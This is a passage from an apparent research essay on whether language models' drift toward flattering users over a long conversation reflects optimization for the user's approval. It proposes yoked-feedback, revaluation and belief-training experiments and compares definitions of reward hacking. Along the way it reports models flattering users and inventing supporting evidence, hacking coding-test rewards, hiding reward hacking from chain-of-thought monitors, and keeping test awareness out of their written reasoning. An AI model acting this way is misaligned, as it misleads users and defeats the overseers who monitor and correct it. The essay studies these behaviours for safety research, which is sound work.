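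In the discussion, one of the post's authors guesses that the effects come almost entirely from a "bag of misaligned heuristics" and doubts that the model thinks much about the grader. Another commenter replies that larger models often reason about graders, and cites the contrastive-belief experiments on o3 as evidence that this awareness matters. Both could be right about different models.

### Looking for the user's predicted approval

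Researchers do not yet appear to have found an estimate of a particular user's approval that a model uses to choose among replies. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026), probably the closest work, asked models what they assumed about a user and trained probes to find the same assumptions in the models' activations. Steering the activations along the probes' directions reduced social sycophancy. *Social Priors* (2026) uses the same approach and has the model rate from 0 to 1 how far the user wants validation, is in the right, knows more than the model and wants an objective view. It describes validation-seeking as the most common assumption and says that models often leave such assumptions unstated.

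A model that assumes the bicycle-shop user wants validation might use that assumption to forecast that criticism will disappoint them. It might instead predict what people usually say to someone who wants validation, which requires no forecast of the user's reaction. Reducing the assumption should reduce flattery in both cases. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* leans toward the second explanation, since it describes models as reproducing the norms of human conversation even though users often expect objective information from an AI.

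Models can also represent reward in a more general sense. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies a small set of "value neurons" that encode an estimate of how well the current state will turn out, and "dopamine neurons" that encode the error in that estimate from one step to the next. An optimizer could use these quantities, but they concern success at a task rather than approval. *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (2023) used probes to recover from a model's activations whether its training feedback had favored a piece of text. We would expect this result from a model shaped by approval, whether or not it now pursues approval.

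Finding information about the user's reaction inside the model would not show that the model is optimizing for a good one. A model that predicts conversations well has to carry some information about what the user will say next. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) makes this point about stories, where information about a later event may just help with the current sentence. A model may also predict a good reaction without that prediction changing its reply.

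Better evidence would start with an estimate of the user's reaction that differs between possible replies to the same user. Suppose researchers found activity corresponding to "this user would welcome criticism of the plan" and strengthened it. If the model then wrote the user's next message, the simulated user should respond more warmly to criticism. That would confirm that the activity represents a reaction. If the model's own next reply also became more critical, the estimate would be helping to choose replies. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* cites a similar standard for planning, under which an intervention should change both the future target and the text that prepares for it.

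The researchers would also have to check that the model had not changed its estimate of the shop's chances or become blunter with everyone. Even then, a narrow rule might link the forecast to the reply. A model with a goal should be able to use the same forecast in many ways, such as praising one user's plan and correcting the spelling of another who likes to be corrected.

In a long conversation, a direction that represents approval at turn one might represent something else by turn ten, so the experimenter would need to test it again at each stage. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports a direction that, when added with an empty context, made a model answer as if questions were factual. After a conversation about chakras, adding the same direction had the opposite effect on questions about chakras.

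### What a model writes about its reasons

The reasoning a model writes before it replies may not show whether it is optimizing for the user's approval. Suppose its reasoning at turn seven of the bicycle-shop conversation includes "the user seems discouraged, so I should be more positive". That sentence may have determined the reply, but a considerate assistant would write the same sort of thing. If the reasoning discusses only rent and subscribers, the user's expected reaction could still have affected the verdict.

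What a model writes can diverge from its internal activity, as research on whether models know they are being tested shows. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compared a probe for this awareness with what the models wrote. Both signals grew stronger after further training, but the prompts with the highest probe scores were not necessarily the ones on which a model mentioned a test. A study of the motives that models state could likewise get the overall trend right and still be wrong about a particular conversation.

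Internal methods can't always detect what a model leaves out of its reasoning. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) trained a model to keep its awareness of tests out of its reasoning and reveal it with a special mark in its reply. The mark showed when the model was aware, so the researchers could check other methods against it. Ten kinds of probe, 22 readouts of another type and a model trained to answer questions about activations did not consistently beat chance. If a model had learned to leave approval out of its reasoning, a failure to find it with these tools would be weak evidence that it was absent.

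Asking the model directly has a different problem, which is that the model could infer its answer from the transcript. At turn ten, the bicycle-shop model could say that it praised the plan to encourage the user, but anyone who had read the conversation could say the same. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore does not count a self-report as introspection if the model could have inferred it from its own earlier output. Some models explain their own activations better than other models can explain them. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that this advantage comes from how models are built, because a model already works in its own internal format and an outside model has to translate it.

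## Experiments that could separate the readings in long conversations

Some current tests of drift don't let the user's messages vary in response to the model, which an experiment separating the two readings would require. SycoDrift, the benchmark in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, gives each model a fixed context and one pre-written message, then scores a single reply. This makes comparisons between models fair, but it gives an approval-seeking model no reactions to its own replies to learn from.

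*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would act differently if their actions influenced the world differently. To apply this idea to the bicycle-shop conversation, an experimenter would keep the evidence about the plan the same and change only how the user reacts to the replies. The user would describe the plan in the first message. From then until turn ten, the user would send only warm or cool reactions that don't mention the plan, such as "That really helps, thanks" or "Hm, not quite what I needed". At turn ten the user would ask for an overall verdict, and a judge who saw only the plan and the verdict would decide whether the verdict was inflated.

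The experiment uses a verdict as its outcome because Shapira and colleagues warn that inflated feedback and factual deference may have different causes. All the conversations should also be the same length, since Jain and colleagues found that agreement tends to rise with any user context.

### Contingent and yoked feedback

The yoked design comes from experiments in which pairs of dogs received electric shocks. One dog could switch the shock off by pushing a panel with its head. The other dog's panel had no effect, and its shocks stopped only when its partner's did. A day later, each dog could escape shocks by jumping over a low barrier. The dogs that had been able to end the shocks learned to escape, and most of their partners did not. Both dogs in a pair had received the same shocks, so the shocks alone could not explain the difference.

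In the conversational version, the user reacts warmly whenever the model's last reply contained more praise than criticism, and coolly otherwise. A second conversation with the same model and plan repeats those reactions in the same order, whatever the model writes. If the model is optimizing for approval, it should drift steadily toward praise only in the first conversation. Updating, persona inference and a trained habit all predict much the same drift in both.

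The psychologist Russell Church objected that the two animals in a pair are different individuals. Each shock ends when the animal in control presses, so the timing suits that animal better than its partner, and testing more pairs does not remove the bias. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) avoids this problem by using two identical copies of a language model. During training, both copies played a two-turn game and received the same rewards, but only one copy's answers determined those rewards. That copy later learned a new task faster than the other in all eight pairs.

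But the copies had also practised different answers. Those with control gave the rewarded answer in 4,039 of 4,096 games, and their partners gave it in only 634. In a second experiment, Schulz therefore wrote the answers for both copies in advance and varied only whether the rewards followed a particular answer. Control still made a difference. An experimenter could do the same in conversation by scripting the first nine replies and letting the model write only the final verdict. Both transcripts would contain the same praise and the same number of thank-yous, but the thank-yous would follow the praise in only one of them. This would remove any effect of differences in the assistant's earlier wording, but it would test the model on replies it did not write.

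Yoked feedback can also make a conversation odd, for example when the user thanks the model for a harsh reply. Random reactions would be worse. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026), which trained small artificial agents, took the yoked feedback from a single other episode, so the feedback was coherent in itself even though it no longer matched what the agent was doing. In a chat, vague reactions would help because they fit almost any reply. Judges could then try to tell the yoked conversations from the contingent ones.

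The closest experiment within a context window is by Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*. They asked models to write sentences that would raise or lower a score, which a program computed from the model's internal activity and displayed after each turn. Control sessions displayed random scores instead. By turn 20, relative to the control sessions, Gemma-4-31B had moved its score by 24 points on a 100-point scale and Qwen3.5-27B by 11. Three other models differed from their control sessions by no more than a point. The results show what models can do when told to move the score. A yoked test of a user's approval in ordinary conversation has been proposed but not yet run.

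### A user who rewards criticism

Højmark and colleagues cite a reinforcement-learning agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right rather than to look for the coin. Moving the coin shows which of the two an agent has learned. In the bicycle-shop conversation, the equivalent test is to have the user react warmly to criticism and coolly to praise.

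If a user welcomes criticism and reacts coolly to compliments, an optimizer should become more critical. A model with a habit of softening after disappointment should become more complimentary, because its compliments would draw cool reactions that prompt more compliments. Updating predicts no difference between this user and one who welcomes praise, because both make the same claims about the plan. The prediction from persona inference is less clear. A user who welcomes criticism is more likely to be talking to a frank adviser, so persona inference might also predict more criticism.

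The experiment needs both users, because comparing just one with a yoked copy would not be enough. Baldelli and colleagues point out that real scores differ from random ones in several ways. For example, real scores are correlated from one turn to the next, which might push a model in the same direction whether it is trying to raise the score or lower it. They therefore subtract the effect under one instruction from the effect under the other, which cancels any shift common to both. Comparing a user who rewards praise with one who rewards criticism would cancel these shifts without any instruction.

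A model's verdicts may also move more easily in one direction, because the model is gentle by default or because its first verdict is already near the bottom of the scale. Conversations with a user who shows no reaction would show where the verdicts end up without feedback. This design is also a proposal. Monea and colleagues reversed feedback in context, but their feedback was about whether answers were right or wrong.

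### A worked example with four groups

Crossing the two feedback rules with the two kinds of delivery gives four groups of conversations. The percentages in this table are invented to illustrate what share of conversations might end in an inflated verdict under each reading.

| Reading | Praise earns warmth, contingent | Criticism earns warmth, contingent | Praise earns warmth, yoked copy | Criticism earns warmth, yoked copy | Interaction |
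|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updating on the claim | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| Inferring a persona from the user's warmth | 60% | 50% | 60% | 50% | 0 points |
| Habit of softening after disappointment | 50% | 60% | 50% | 60% | 0 points |
| In-context optimization | 70% | 30% | 50% | 50% | 40 points |

In the yoked groups, the rule is the one that produced the original reactions. The interaction measures how much more the rule matters when the reactions depend on the model's own replies:

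interaction = (praise rule − criticism rule, contingent) − (praise rule − criticism rule, yoked)

The second row shows why the yoked groups are necessary. Suppose the model tends to praise, so it receives more warm messages from the user who likes praise. The extra warmth could suggest an agreeable assistant and raise the rate of inflated verdicts from 50% to 60%. With only the contingent groups, this increase would look like approval-seeking. The yoked conversations contain the same extra warmth, so they show the same difference, and subtracting one difference from the other gives zero.

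A large interaction still would not prove that the model forecasts approval. Training could have taught it to keep its tone after the user thanks it and change its tone after the user responds coolly. This rule would lead the model to praise one user and criticize the other when feedback is contingent, but would produce no consistent tone when feedback is yoked. The results would match the last row of the table even if the model never predicted the user's reaction, so the experimenter would also need to test whether the value of that reaction affects its replies.

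To estimate how many conversations the experiment needs, suppose that the true rates in two groups are 60% and 50%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with the conventional 5% risk of a false positive, each group needs about 385 conversations:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.50 × 0.50) ÷ 0.10² ≈ 385

The estimate of an interaction includes the random error of all four groups, so detecting a 10-point interaction would take about 780 conversations per group, or more than 3,100 in total. Fewer than 50 per group would be enough to detect the 40-point interaction in the table.

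Each turn depends on the ones before it, so scoring all ten turns in 385 conversations would yield fewer than 3,850 independent observations. If the scores of any two turns in a conversation have a correlation of 0.5, ten turns provide about as much information as 1.8 independent ones. The analysis should also keep each yoked conversation with its partner, as Schulz did by counting each pair as one observation. The plans should vary, because hundreds of conversations about one bicycle shop might show only how the model judges that shop.

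### Revaluation

Outcome devaluation tests whether an animal acts for the sake of a result. A rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the food unattractive, typically by pairing it with an injection of lithium chloride, which causes nausea, and gives the rat another chance to press. The rat should press less if it was pressing to get the food, but carry on if pressing has become a habit. According to *Predictive representations* (2024), rats press less after moderate training but often keep pressing after extensive training. *Navigation through the complex world* (2023) calls behaviour goal-directed if it changes when the link between the action and the outcome changes, or when the value of the outcome does.

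In the conversational equivalent, a user thanks the model for praise for seven turns, then reveals that the thanks were sarcastic. The experiment should measure the first reply after that, because later replies could reflect new feedback. Only a model that is optimizing for approval should fully change course in that reply. A model that repeats whatever the user thanked it for should keep praising, since the revelation doesn't change which replies received thanks.

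Sarcasm is also hostile, and a hostile user might make any assistant more guarded. To control for this, the user in another group could reveal something friendly with the same implications, such as "I go quiet when I'm impressed". This turns the user's cool reactions to criticism into signs of approval, so an optimizer has the same reason to stop praising. A model that only matches the user's mood should respond to the two revelations in opposite ways. To measure the effect of surprise, the user in a further group could reveal something irrelevant, such as that they have been dictating their messages.

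Alternatively, the user could say at turn eight that the final verdict will go into a file that nobody reads. This resembles the audience test in prompt experiments, but here the model has already had seven turns to learn what the user likes. If the model is optimizing only for this user's reactions, it should return to its ordinary judgment of the plan. The announcement could also suggest a formal document, so a control group should request the same document for the user to read.

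A model that kept praising might still have been seeking approval. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on a game in which they chose which potion to brew and then had to find its recipe. Human players explored gradually, while most of the models either exploited a single solution or performed surprisingly badly. A model that tends to stick with one solution might keep praising long after praise had stopped working. The experimenter can check for this by telling the same model to please the user and then revealing the sarcasm. If the model still keeps praising, its failure to stop in the main experiment doesn't show whether it was seeking approval.

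*Predictive representations* describes how an animal can pass a devaluation test without planning ahead, by storing which outcomes usually follow an action and looking up what they are now worth. A model that had learned "praise leads to effusive thanks" could respond to the news about sarcasm in the same way. It would still be choosing replies by their expected approval, but less flexibly than a model that planned ahead. To test for this, the user could announce that a business partner who dislikes flattery will answer from now on. This changes the link between praise and thanks but not the value of thanks, so a model that relied on the stored link would be slow to adjust.

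Revaluing a user's approval partway through a conversation with a language model remains a proposal.

### Approval by unusual means, or only later

Praise is a poor test of approval-seeking because so many kinds of model would produce it. A formal measure by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, makes this precise. It scores behaviour by how much better one can predict it by assuming a goal than by assuming random choice. In their example, a mouse can go left or right and moves toward a piece of cheese 80% of the time:

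score = 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ 0.19

A mouse that always went toward the cheese would score 0.69. The score is zero for any goal that the system's actions can't affect, so with yoked feedback even a model trying hard to win approval would score zero. When MacDermott and colleagues made a goal easier to reach, the score for pursuing it fell, because more of the possible behaviours would have reached it anyway.

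A test should therefore provide stronger evidence if the user's approval depends on an unusual act rather than on any pleasant reply. The act has to make the advice slightly worse, because otherwise a considerate assistant would do it too. Suppose the user mentions in passing that they warm to advisers who never use figures. An optimizer might leave out the four months of rent, whereas a sensible assistant would still mention the figure because the advice is worse without it. Updating and most habits predict no change, and persona inference predicts one only if the inferred character would act on such hints.

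The model might also treat the remark as an instruction. To test for this, the user in a control group could make the same remark about a brother who will never see the conversation. If the model drops the figures just as often, approval was not the reason. The experimenter should choose the unusual act at random from a long list, so that a learned link between one act and approval from training can't explain the result.

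A related test would let the model give up a little approval now to gain more later. The user could say at the start that they sulk when someone finds a flaw but are very grateful a few turns later. In a control group, the user would say they are grateful at first and resentful later. Both descriptions suggest someone with mixed feelings about criticism, so both should favor much the same kind of assistant. An optimizer that looks several turns ahead should criticize more in the first group, while one that considers only the next reaction should criticize more in the control group. Updating, persona inference and habits predict little difference between the groups.

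A model could fail either test because it is bad at planning. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that consistent failure may reflect limited ability rather than the absence of a goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, address this by measuring how much of its ability a model uses:

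goal-directedness = (actual result − result of random choices) ÷ (best result its abilities allow − result of random choices)

In one experiment, models built towers from blocks whose heights they could measure only roughly. Most models estimated a block's height reasonably well when that was the whole task, but much worse when it was one step in building a tower. These models evidently did not make full use of their ability to estimate heights while building.

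To apply the formula to approval, researchers could tell the model in some conversations to win as many warm reactions as possible, and use its success rate there as an estimate of the best it can do. Suppose random choices win a warm reaction 40% of the time, the instructed model 80%, and the same model without the instruction 50%. The uninstructed model's score would be 0.25. Under the rule that rewards praise, a model that flattered out of habit would also score well, so the score is more informative when approval depends on criticism or an unusual act.

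Instructed conversations also make a null result easier to interpret, as shown by an experiment in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026). They asked seven models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If the piece won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as saving a number of people or animals. The outcome was either one the model had consistently ranked high when asked to choose or one it had ranked low. Excluding ties, blind judges preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome in 51.2% of comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance.

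By contrast, responses to a prompt with an explicit plea to do well won 76.8% of comparisons against responses to the same prompt without it, so the models could do better work and the judges could recognize it. Of the experiments in this area, this one comes closest to changing only the reward for success, though approval was not among the rewards. It also suggests that asking a model whether it likes being thanked would reveal little about whether it works for thanks. The tests of unusual means and delayed approval are proposals.

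### Beliefs about users that are not in the prompt

The designs so far all put their manipulation in the conversation, where the model may treat it as unreliable. The contrastive training that Højmark and colleagues ran on o3 avoids this problem, but it targeted beliefs about graders. A proposed extension would train one copy of a model to believe that people seeking business advice like praise, and another copy to believe that they like criticism. Both copies would then judge the same bicycle-shop plan, with no feedback from the user.

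If the model is an optimizer, the first copy should give a more favorable verdict. If the model is only updating on the claim, or has a habit that responds only to the user's words, the two copies should give the same verdict. The main confound is that documents about users who love praise may also imply that business advisers usually give it, so the model might be imitating those advisers. The documents should therefore state that advisers are equally frank with everyone. A second pair of copies could learn the same contrasting facts about people who use recipe apps, to check whether reading a lot about praise is enough to change the verdict.

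The experimenter also needs to know that the training worked. A copy might answer correctly when asked what users like but never use that fact when judging a plan. In that case, two identical verdicts would not be evidence for or against approval-seeking.

### When the manipulation is itself context

The most serious objection to all of these experiments is that they give the model information, which a conditioning model can treat as evidence about who is speaking. When a user thanks the model for praise and the praise becomes more frequent, the transcript looks like the record of an adviser who adapts to the client, so the most likely continuation is more adaptation. If the client then reveals that the thanks were sarcastic, many such advisers would change their tone. Conditioning could therefore produce both the interaction and the response to revaluation.

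In its broadest form, the objection is impossible to refute. Whatever a model does, one can imagine a character who would do that in each context and claim the model inferred that character. But the optimization reading is just as flexible when unconstrained. MacDermott and colleagues note that any behaviour looks like the pursuit of some goal if one can tailor the goal to the behaviour. They avoid this by deciding beforehand which variables the goal may depend on and excluding the system's own actions. For the bicycle shop, this means measuring the user's reactions rather than how much praise the model gives. A defender of conditioning should likewise have to specify beforehand which character the transcript suggests.

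Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that a measure of goal-directedness indicates only how well a formal model fits a system, and can't be objective. A mouse that runs toward cheese might want that piece of cheese, any cheese or an end to its hunger. A model that appears to want approval might be after thanks, a cheerful user or a longer conversation. This ambiguity limits how precisely we can identify the goal, but experiments can still compare how well two accounts predict behavior in new conditions. Revaluation can also narrow down the goal. For example, if a model stops giving praise once it learns that the user's thanks were sarcastic, it was not after the words of thanks themselves.

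Part of the objection supports the optimization reading, since a model that plays an approval-seeking assistant still has to forecast the user's reaction, and so counts as optimizing. The philosopher Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, observes that an actor can track a character's pain without being in pain. That distinction matters for whether a model has feelings, but a role-played forecast still changes the advice the user receives.

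A real problem is that a character might respond to the manipulation for a reason other than winning approval. For example, a proud adviser might turn cold out of hurt feelings on learning that the thanks were sarcastic. One experiment can't rule out such characters, but each additional experiment reduces the number who fit all the results. The proud adviser has no reason to become more critical when a quiet user says that silence means they are impressed. An obliging adviser might leave out figures to suit the user but would not deliberately displease them to earn gratitude later.

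Another experiment could test a case where the evidence about the assistant's character favors one reply and the expected approval favors another. The experimenter could script nine flattering replies to an impassive user, then add a line to the user's profile saying that only criticism impresses them. The transcript would contain much more evidence for an agreeable assistant than for a frank one. Persona inference predicts that the flattery will mostly continue, whereas optimization predicts criticism in the next reply. In a control group, the added line would describe the user's brother instead, which would again show how much of the change comes from merely mentioning criticism.

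An experimenter may be able to measure what conditioning predicts by presenting the same transcript as a conversation between two strangers and asking the model to predict the adviser's next reply. Baldelli and colleagues made a comparable check by letting outside models write the sentences for which another model received a score. Outside models of similar competence moved the score about as far, so the scored model's success was no evidence that it had special access to its own activity. If the bicycle-shop model follows the user's approval no more closely than it predicts a stranger would, prediction is enough to explain its behavior. If it follows approval much more closely, prediction of an ordinary adviser is not enough, though the model might predict its own character differently.

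Optimization would remain the better explanation if verdicts followed both feedback rules but not the yoked copies, and if the first reply after revaluation changed in the same direction for hostile and friendly news. The case for optimization would be stronger still if the model used unusual means only with users whose approval those means would win. The only character consistent with all these results would be one who tracks the user's approval and acts to get it.

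Conditioning or habit would be the better explanation if the model drifted equally in contingent and yoked conversations, kept drifting toward praise when criticism earned the user's warmth, and changed little after revaluation. This inference holds only if the same model succeeds at each test when told to seek approval. A model that responded to contingency but not to revaluation would most likely be repeating whatever the user had thanked it for.

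## Whether the drift should be called reward hacking

Even if experiments settled how the bicycle-shop model chooses its replies, researchers could still disagree about whether its drift is reward hacking, because they define the term differently. Some definitions require only that a measured signal rises while the thing it was meant to measure gets worse. Others also require the system to be acting on the signal.

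### When approval rises and the advice gets worse

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) define reward hacking as optimizing an imperfect proxy reward in a way that leads to poor performance on the true reward. In the bicycle-shop conversation, the proxy is the user's warmth and the true reward is how well the advice serves the user. They call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected score can never lower the expected true score, and prove that almost no proxy meets this condition. If a system can behave in any way, including randomly, an imperfect proxy is unhackable only if either it or the true reward never varies.

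A user's approval is therefore hackable, but so is nearly every other useful proxy. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that we can't tell whether a particular system performs well or badly just from knowing that a proxy is hackable. To judge the bicycle-shop model, we need to know how bad its advice must get before the drift counts as reward hacking.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) sets this threshold at the true reward earned by a base policy, meaning some ordinary way of behaving. A system that optimizes the proxy is reward hacking if it earns less true reward than the base policy. In one of the paper's examples, a traffic simulation, the true aim is to reduce total commuting time, so a policy that does well on the proxy is reward hacking if it produces longer commutes than typical human driving.

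For drift, a natural base policy is the same model reading the same plan in a fresh conversation. Suppose this base policy gives an inflated verdict 20% of the time and pleases the user 50% of the time. If those figures rise to 60% and 80% after ten turns of warm and cool reactions, approval has gone up and the advice is worse than the model would otherwise have given. This comparison would miss a model that also inflated its verdict 60% of the time in a fresh conversation. Detecting that model's flattery would require a different base policy, such as a competent human adviser.

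The true aim is also not obvious. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) treats a user's prompt as a proxy for what the user intends, since people leave out requirements and assumptions. The bicycle-shop user asked for "something more constructive". If they wanted ideas for covering the rent, praise matched the tone they asked for but didn't help with the rent. If they had already decided to resign and wanted encouragement, the model arguably gave them what they asked for, although the advice still left them worse informed about the money.

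Skalse and colleagues' definition also requires something to be optimizing the proxy. A base model that had never been trained on ratings could drift toward praise because flattering transcripts tend to stay flattering, and then nothing would have optimized for the user's warmth. The essay *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* defines the term more loosely, requiring only that a model's actions do well on the proxy and poorly on the goal. Under that definition, the base model's drift would count as reward hacking.

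### When the model acts on the signal

A definition based on process would exclude many of the standard examples. The boat that circled for checkpoint rewards had no concept of being scored. It circled because training had reinforced circling. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore say in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that the boat was not reward-seeking.

In Højmark and colleagues' account, neither reward hacking nor reward-seeking implies the other. A model that has learned to add a line of code that skips any difficult test is reward hacking, even if it never considers how its work will be scored. Another model may work out that its grader rewards honest work and do honest work for that reason, which is reward-seeking but involves no hacking.

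Likewise, the quality of a model's advice doesn't show whether it was seeking approval. A model with a habit of softening its criticism for disappointed users could ruin the bicycle-shop advice without predicting anyone's reaction. A model that did predict reactions might give excellent advice to a user who enjoyed being contradicted.

Predicting what an evaluator wants is also different from exploiting the evaluator. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) gives models' written reasoning one score for predicting what an evaluator will accept and another for identifying a way to exploit the gap between that and the real task. It also reports that instruction-tuned models scored higher than their base models on a measure of evaluator modelling, with Llama 3 rising from 0.65 to 0.82. Safety training could partly suppress the hacking that this ability might otherwise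 lead to. In the bicycle-shop example, the model could likewise predict that praise would please the user and still give priority to the problem with the rent.

By Højmark and colleagues' definition, a model that pursued the user's thanks would be reward-seeking only if it believed those thanks were a grade. They also allow that a single model might rely on rules of thumb about user satisfaction in ordinary chat and reason about graders when it writes code.

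### Hacked in training, displayed in conversation

An intermediate view is that the reward hacking happened during training and the conversation only shows its result. *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, an essay from March 2026, distinguishes two things that people call reward hacking. In misspecified-reward exploitation, training reinforces behaviour that scores well but that the developers did not want. In task gaming, a model cheats on a task given in its prompt, for example by rewriting the tests its program has to pass. The essay puts sycophancy in the first group when it comes from a preference model that scores flattery higher than the developers intended, and recommends keeping the term "reward hacking" for that group.

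On this usage, a transcript alone cannot show that a model has hacked a reward, because one also has to know what reward the developers trained it on and what they wanted instead. METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, reasons similarly in a footnote that a commenter quotes under *Confusion around the term reward hacking*. A model receives no reward for its score on METR's tests, so METR takes cheating on them as evidence that training taught the model to cheat.

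*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes models whose training signal really did include users' approval. They were trained partly to earn Love reactions, which users could attach to messages they liked. Messages that ended with "bye, sending love!" had often received them. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% in the original model to 2.0% in a moderately trained version and 2.8% in an aggressively trained one, which sometimes said it repeatedly. Somebody chatting to that last model would see a trick learned in training, but the model might say goodbye without expecting a Love reaction.

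This view is a better explanation of the bicycle-shop model's disposition to flatter than of the drift. For praise to rise over ten turns, either training must have rewarded agreement more once users had made their stance clear, or the conversation must be bringing out a tendency that training strengthened.

| What drives the drift | Outcome definition | Process definition | Did training hack its reward? |
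|---|---|---|---|
| Excess weight on the user's claims | Applies if approval rises and advice gets worse | Does not apply | Yes, if ratings taught the model to defer too much |
| An inferred persona | Applies on the same condition | Applies only if the persona seeks approval | Yes, if ratings made agreeable personas more likely than developers intended |
| A trained habit | Applies on the same condition | Does not apply | Yes, if raters preferred softened replies to accurate ones |
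| Pursuit of the user's approval | Applies on the same condition | Applies | Not necessarily, since a prompt could have set the goal |

Shapira and colleagues note that sycophancy is often described as "social reward hacking", a phrase that combines a claim about training with a claim about what the model is doing now. It would be clearer to say that reward hacking occurred during training where there is evidence about the training, and to call drift in-context reward hacking only where the user's reactions have been shown to cause it. Calling it that would still leave open whether the model was seeking approval or only responding to the reactions.

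The essay on terminology says its two categories nearly merge for a model that seeks reward, because such a model treats training itself as a task to be gamed. In March its author knew of no such models. The o3 results that came out in July make the separation between the categories less secure, although they concern versions of o3 that had received no safety training.

### Choosing a remedy

If the model gives users' claims too much weight, the remedy is to calibrate it by training it to change its mind as much as the evidence warrants. A calibrated model would count the bicycle-shop user's confidence once rather than ten times. The training examples would need to include sound corrections as well as false claims, because measures that reduce deference also tend to make models less responsive to good evidence. Shapira and colleagues add that developers have to decide how much deference is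 appropriate. How much weight to give a user's stated confidence or claimed expertise depends on the system's intended role and the stakes.

Calibration training could fail badly if the diagnosis were wrong. A model enacting an agreeable persona might learn to doubt the forecast of 300 subscribers and still call the plan "excellent". An approval-seeker might learn which answers earn marks on questions with an answer key, but keep flattering people about their business plans, which have no answer key. In both cases, the developers would see better scores on factual tests and might conclude they had solved the problem.

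If the conversation has brought out an agreeable persona, developers could train the Assistant to have a steadier character. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* similarly recommends making models that cheat on tasks less desperate to appear successful and more willing to admit defeat. But character training needs a reward too. Rogero (2026) recounts in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* how OpenAI tried to give its models more personality with a reward model for a "Nerdy" persona. That reward model happened to score replies higher when they mentioned mischievous creatures, and several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins. A reward for candour could go wrong in the same way if it favoured replies that merely sounded blunt.

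If the model is pursuing approval, developers can hide the approval signal or change it. A program could hide it by removing the user's thanks and complaints before the model writes its verdict. This should also help if the model is inferring a persona, since the user's reactions are evidence of what kind of assistant is speaking. It should do little if the model gives too much weight to claims that remain in the text. The user could change the signal by saying that they value criticism. A model seeking approval would then become more critical whether or not the plan deserved it, and might talk the user out of a sound plan.

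Telling the model to stop seeking approval would be simpler, but it might not work. Rogero reproduces METR's results from a coding task on which a model hacked the reward in 80% of attempts. Adding "Please do not cheat" left the rate at 80%, and "Please do not reward hack" lowered it to 70%. When asked to use only methods the task's designer probably intended, the model hacked the reward in 95% of attempts. These results cover only one programming task, and it may be easier for a model to stop flattering than to give up a hack on a problem it can't otherwise solve.

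A more serious mistake would be to penalize any mention of the user's approval in a model's written reasoning. Rogero summarizes research in which developers used a monitor of models' reasoning as part of the training reward, and the models learned to keep hacking but hide it. If the bicycle-shop model were seeking approval, this training could remove the best available evidence of it. If the model were only giving too much weight to the user's confidence, its reasoning would contain little to penalize, and the drift would continue.

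If a model were pursuing approval, a good result on a sycophancy test would also be weaker evidence that it is frank elsewhere, since it may be frank only because the test rewards frankness. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against misbehaviour may then change only the model's beliefs about what is rewarded in which setting. Rogero describes a similar case, in which Anthropic used human feedback to train a model that had learned to reward hack. The bad behaviour disappeared from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. Evaluators who suspected approval-seeking would have to look for it in coding and research as well, using tests that models were unlikely to recognize.

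Some remedies should help whichever diagnosis is right. One is to ask for the verdict in a fresh conversation that contains only the plan and the facts. This removes the repeated claims, the transcript of an agreeable assistant and the record of what the user likes. But somebody has to carry over any facts that came up later without presenting the user's forecast as one of them. A fresh conversation also can't prevent a habit that the first message alone triggers.

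Developers can also correct the reward used in training, since ratings that favour agreement could have produced any of these mechanisms. OpenAI was able to withdraw the flattering GPT-4o update without first determining why the model flattered users. The researchers who trained on Love reactions found that rebalancing that reward against their other objectives effectively limited over-optimization, although they regard the general problem as unsolved. Evaluations can pair each unsupported claim with a justified correction and report both results, so that a model can't score well just by never changing its answer.

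### What the user ends up believing

The model's reason for calling the plan "excellent" may hardly matter to somebody about to quit their job. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) show in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* how much harm can follow from the pattern of replies alone. They were trying to explain why some people became certain of bizarre beliefs after long conversations with chatbots. One accountant came to believe he was trapped in a false universe and cut ties with his family on a chatbot's advice.

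Chandra and colleagues simulated a user who is unsure about a question with two possible answers, such as whether a vaccine is safe, and initially gives each a 50% probability. In each round, the user states one of the answers, with a probability equal to their current belief in it. The bot then privately obtains two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of favouring the true answer, and tells the user about one of them. The user updates their belief by Bayes' rule.

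With a fixed probability π, the bot replies sycophantically, reporting whatever would most increase the user's belief in the answer they just voiced, even if it has to make the evidence up. Otherwise, it picks one of its two pieces of evidence at random and reports it truthfully. The user assumes that the bot always picks at random and reports truthfully.

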